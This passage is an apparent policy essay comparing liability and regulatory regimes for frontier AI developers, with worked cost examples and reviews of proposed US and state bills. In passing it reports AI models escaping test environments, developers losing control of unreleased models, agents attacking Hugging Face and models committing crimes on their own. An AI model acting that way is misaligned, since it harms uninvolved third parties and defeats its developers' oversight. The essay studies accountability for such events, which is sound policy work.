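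Suppose the developer could release up to five models, each with an independent risk and its own safeguard A. The models would earn $20 million, $10 million, $5 million, $3 million and $1 million a year. Each would cost society $2 million a year for the safeguard and $5 million in expected harm, or $7 million in total. Under strict liability the developer pays the full $7 million per model, so it releases only the two that earn more than that. Under negligence it pays only for the safeguards, so it releases four. The two additional models together earn $8 million a year and cost society $14 million.

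In this example, ALARP also limits the developer to two models, because safeguards A and B together cost $6 million per model. That limit comes only from the added expense, so ALARP would not reduce the number of releases if the safeguards were cheap, even if the remaining danger were large.

The argument for strict liability assumes that a company earns roughly what its product is worth. AI developers may earn much less. If users of the third model gained $4 million a year beyond what they paid, the model would be worth releasing, but a developer under strict liability still wouldn't release it.

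### Developers that cannot pay

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it lacks the money to pay what a court might order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets. The utility may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it cannot lose more than its $100 million. It may also spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

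The problem is less severe under negligence, where proper care frees the company from liability altogether. Under strict liability, care only makes a payment less likely. If W is the most the developer in the example can pay, it will buy A under negligence when

10/10,000 × W > $2 million, so W > $2 billion

Under strict liability A halves the expected payment instead of removing it, so the developer buys A only when

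5/10,000 × W > $2 million, so W > $4 billion

A developer with $3 billion would therefore buy the safeguard under negligence but not under strict liability. This advantage depends on courts correctly identifying negligence. If victims could prove it only half the time, the minimum wealth at which a developer would buy the safeguard under negligence would also rise to $4 billion. If they could prove it less often than that, negligence would give the weaker incentive. A large parent company can also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns very little, which lowers W without making anybody safer.

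Insurance may not solve the problem, because a company that cannot pay full damages has less reason to buy it. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might owe $100,000. For this person, 70% of the premium for full cover would go towards losses they would never have to bear. Legislators could make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such rules can improve companies' decisions about risk but may exclude some companies that have few assets but whose activities are worthwhile.

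Compulsory insurance makes developers more careful only if the insurer can check their precautions. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a policy covering the whole $10 billion would cost about $10 million a year without filter A and $5 million with it. The developer would spend $2 million on the filter to save $5 million. But if the insurer could not tell whether the filter worked, it would charge the same either way, and the developer would have no financial reason to install the filter. *Liability for Accidents* deals mainly with harms that courts can value and insurers can cover, and neither would be possible for a catastrophe that killed millions.

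American nuclear law deliberately leaves part of the problem in place. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress capped the industry's liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues credit the cap with helping victims get paid quickly, but note that limiting liability does not limit the harm. In the example, capping AI liability at $2 billion would have the same effect as the developer having only $2 billion. The cap is workable for nuclear power because a regulator requires safeguards whether or not liability would make them worth buying.

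### Dangers a company would rather not find

The calculations so far apply to a developer that knows the risk. A developer can sometimes save money by not finding out, particularly if the law punishes only those who knew about a danger or requires developers to report the dangers they know about.

Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20 percent chance of revealing a danger that would force a $20 million delay, so the expected cost of testing is $5 million. If the danger is present, releasing the model causes an expected $50 million in harm, so the expected harm from releasing it untested is $10 million. A developer that pays for all harm will therefore run the test, while one liable only for known dangers will skip it. Negligence creates an incentive between these two, because a court can decide that a reasonable developer would have run the test, but the victim may have to prove what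 it would have found.

Japan's nuclear industry had a similar problem before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Research that Kierans and colleagues cite found that its governance system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious safety problems persisted while everyone followed the formal procedures. Kierans and colleagues think this contributed directly to the disaster.

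The evidence on whether AI developers look for and disclose safety problems is mixed. ARI and its allies wrote to Senate leaders in September that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of missing or ignoring warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody has shown that the company deliberately avoided looking for them. Anthropic searched for break-ins by its own models and published what it found, although it had good reason to check its records after seeing a rival get into trouble.

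A legislator who wants companies to look for dangers can protect those that report them, or make it harder for those that don't look to defend themselves in court. Britain's reverse burden of proof does the second, because an employer that never investigated a safeguard will struggle to prove that it was not reasonably practicable.

### Paperwork and convenient estimates

Companies also respond to a standard by improving the documents that regulators read. Kierans and colleagues want developers to document far more. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of nuclear governance could greatly reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. This gives a company a reason to manage its risks well, but also to exaggerate how well it manages them. Complying only on paper is especially easy when a company's duty is to follow a plan it wrote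 itself. The developer in the example could promise to "consider" reviewing suspicious accounts, then meet that promise by holding a quarterly meeting without ever hiring a reviewer.

Numerical standards give developers an incentive to adjust their estimates. At a disproportion factor of three, the developer can avoid buying B by estimating that it costs just over $6 million instead of $4 million. At a factor of ten, the developer would have to claim more than $20 million, which a regulator would notice more easily. A higher factor therefore makes the standard both stricter and harder to cheat.

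Under a benefit-risk test, the developer would exaggerate benefits instead. Suppose a model is worth $8 million a year and its expected loss without safeguards is $10 million, so it fails the test. The developer can pass by buying safeguard A, or by hiring a consultant to add $3 million to the estimated benefits. But successful models are worth so much more than $10 million that their developers would seldom need to exaggerate. No frontier AI law in force uses such a test, so there is no record yet of how developers would behave under one.

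### Leaving the market

Suppose the model earns $20 million a year before safeguards. The developer will keep selling it under negligence, where compliance costs $2 million, and under ALARP, where it costs $6 million. The developer will withdraw the model under the one-in-5,000 limit, where compliance costs $36 million, and must withdraw it under an absolute duty. If the risk estimates are right, withdrawal wastes $13 million a year, because with A alone the model earns $20 million and costs society $7 million. If the true danger is ten times as great, A leaves an expected loss of $50 million a year and withdrawal is the right result.

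Companies do not always stop an activity that the law forbids. British factories kept using grindstones they could not guard as the law required, until ministers relaxed the rule. An AI developer with a popular product might also expect the government to relax the rules, and would have more money than those factories to lobby for the change.

Strict rules can also change which developers stay in the market. A fixed cost of $36 million is a serious obstacle for a young company but a small expense for the largest ones. Some exits would make the public safer, because the companies least able to pay for safeguards may also be least able to pay for the damage from a disaster. But exits also reduce competition among the developers that remain.

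### Lax custom and broken promises

If a court or regulator judges a developer by what its rivals do, each company has a reason to be no more careful than its least careful rival. The T.J. Hooper, a case about tugboats without radios, allows American judges to find a whole industry negligent, but a judge has to be confident enough to do it. If no developer had bought a particular safeguard, victims would need an expert to explain why all of them should have.

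Competition has already affected what companies promise. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous models, so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety document and published one about three weeks later. It explained that the release had been experimental.

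In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development of models if their required safeguards were not ready. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. That may well be true, but even the least careful developer can make the same argument.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* goes further. It asserts that in two years each of the three leading developers "walked back or worked around" its own commitments, and that no outside standard prevented this. Some of these changes may not be retreats, since a company may learn that a safeguard does little. But the competitive explanations support a common rule, because a developer that wants to buy B but fears losing customers can buy it without that risk once its rivals must buy it too.

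A law that enforces companies' own promises can make the problem worse. Suppose the developer promises B in the framework that California's SB 53 requires. B costs $4 million a year, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a court counted fewer than four violations a year, the developer would save money by dropping B and paying the penalties. It could also lawfully weaken its framework. A cautious lawyer would advise it not to promise B.

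Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained in November that "companies write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments. A government limit on tolerable risk does not change when a rival cuts corners. Strict liability does not change either, since a developer would owe the same damages whatever its competitors did.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already apply strict liability to some activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a person hit by rubble from blasting and one whose neighbour's pet tiger bites off their hand. The blaster and the tiger's owner must pay even if they took reasonable precautions. Weil argues that the law should treat developing frontier AI in much the same way.

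According to Shavell's *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), courts generally impose strict liability only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Whether frontier AI counts as uncommon could depend on whether a judge looks at training, which very few companies do, or use, which ordinary people do every day. Shavell thinks courts should stop requiring that the activity be uncommon, because strict liability encourages precautions that courts cannot see and discourages excessive activity however common the activity is, and because a common danger can do more total harm than a rare one.

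The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. A developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion of property damage. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

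If several frontier developers contributed to a harmful model, victims could recover their full damages from any one of them, even if the others could not pay. The bill also covers companies that control a developer's day-to-day decisions, so a parent company could not easily avoid liability for a subsidiary it ran. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any use of the model for five years. Businesses that only use or resell a model would owe nothing under the bill, and contracts that made them cover the developer's liability would be void.

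The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only the company that built a model has the evidence about its design and training, and that strict liability would give developers a strong reason to make models safe before release. The first argument is convincing, although victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. The second is less convincing for the largest disasters, because the bill requires neither insurance nor a minimum level of assets. It would lead a rich developer to buy A in the example but give a developer with $2 billion almost no extra reason to buy anything. The bill's civil penalties, normally at most $5 million per violation, would add little.

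The bill also counts deaths over any 12-month period, not only those from a single event. A widely used model that gave good medical advice could save 10,000 people a year and contribute to the deaths of 100 others through rare errors. Its developer would be strictly liable for those deaths, with no credit for the lives saved. This could discourage the kind of use that does the most good.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) objects that private insurance would cover unexpected AI losses more efficiently than no-fault liability, as it already does for car accidents and medical bills. It would probably pay ordinary victims faster and without a trial. But if victims buy the insurance, the developer has no reason to buy A unless the victims' insurers can recover the money from the developer.

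Insurers may also be unable to cover the worst cases. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to respond to most of the AI losses seen so far, but it treats catastrophes separately. For a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, it favours strict, limited and exclusive liability, similar to nuclear law. Limiting liability would make the risk easier to insure but weaken the incentive to prevent losses above the limit.

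### A product liability alternative

The Future of Life Institute has also written a milder bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, which still requires proof that a model was defective but makes this easier to prove. It treats a frontier model as a product and lists what a court should consider, including whether people could realistically have stopped the model and whether the developer tested it properly. Following the state of the art would not be a complete defence.

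The bill addresses developers that would rather not know about their models' risks. It would require them to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer could not produce these records, the court could assume that they would have counted against it. A developer that skipped a test would therefore have to explain the missing results and would have a weaker claim that its model was sound. Developers would probably still argue about what counts as a reasonable test.

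### Making small accidents pay for large ones

No damages award can compensate for human extinction, and no company could pay for a smaller disaster that killed millions. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI would come from such cases. He proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for smaller accidents that a developer can still pay for.

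Suppose a model has a one in 100 chance each year of a $100 million accident, and a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 million a year, but the developer will ignore nearly all of it. To make the developer bear that cost, a court would add punitive damages after each smaller accident of

$10 million ÷ 1/100 = $1 billion

The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the judge thought the catastrophe was ten times as likely, the punitive damages would be $10 billion.

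Weil also concedes that a company might eliminate the small warning accidents while doing little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. A developer could, for example, stop its agents from causing visible damage during tests without changing whatever would make a more capable model dangerous. It would owe no damages and might look safer than before. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only where the cheapest ways of preventing the small accidents would also reduce the larger risk. The restriction is sensible, but judges would need to understand the technology very well to apply it.

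By February 2026 his framework combined punitive damages, strict liability and compulsory insurance, with more insurance required for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). Insurance would cover insurable losses, and punitive damages would cover the rest.

### Whether liability can do most of the work

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability deals with the central problem directly, because it makes developers pay for the risks they impose on others. He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought liability should mostly fill gaps until legislators could create proper regulation.

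Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability and regulation by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims might never sue, and how much each system costs to run. Developers know their models better than officials do, which favours liability. Their inability to pay for a catastrophe favours regulation, as does the difficulty of tracing a cyberattack or an epidemic to one model. Liability costs little to run when no harm occurs, but it could not work after human extinction because no courts would remain.

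These factors suggest that the right legal tool depends on the size of the harm. If a break-in causes $100 million in damage, a court can assess the loss and order a large developer to pay for it. If a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, somebody has to require the safeguard beforehand.

### Liability proposals in Congress and Illinois

The SAFE AI Act would use both standards. Hashim and colleagues describe its liability rule for models' unintended actions. That rule would clearly fit the attack on Hugging Face, where agents harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. It would fit much less well if a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, because the model would be doing what its user intended. Depending on the Act's final text, a court might have to decide whose intention matters.

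*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. The AI LEAD Act, also before the U.S. Congress, would create a federal right to sue companies that develop or deploy AI and would restrict contract terms that unfairly limit liability.

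The federal RISE Act would protect a developer from lawsuits in return for publishing how it trained and tested its system, the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, and the system's known failures. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that the developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly or failed to update the documents within 30 days of finding a new flaw.

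The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would offer a similar bargain for much larger harms. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release, would be liable for a "critical harm" only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also qualify for this protection by having a similar protocol and either agreeing to follow the European Union's code or letting a federal agency evaluate its models. It could skip the documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated.

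The case for a shield is that developers will publish more if their own documents cannot expose them to ruinous liability, and that without one a company could lose everything over an accident nobody foresaw. But SB 3444 protects careless developers as well as unlucky ones. The developer in the example could leave out safeguard A, which costs less than half the harm it prevents, and owe nothing unless a court found the omission reckless. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so a company would also benefit from not looking beyond the tests in its own protocol.

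The bill defines critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from crimes that a model commits on its own. If a careless developer's model helped someone use a chemical weapon, ordinary negligence law would apply if the attack killed 50 people, but the shield would apply if it killed 100. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, strict liability begins at the same number of deaths.
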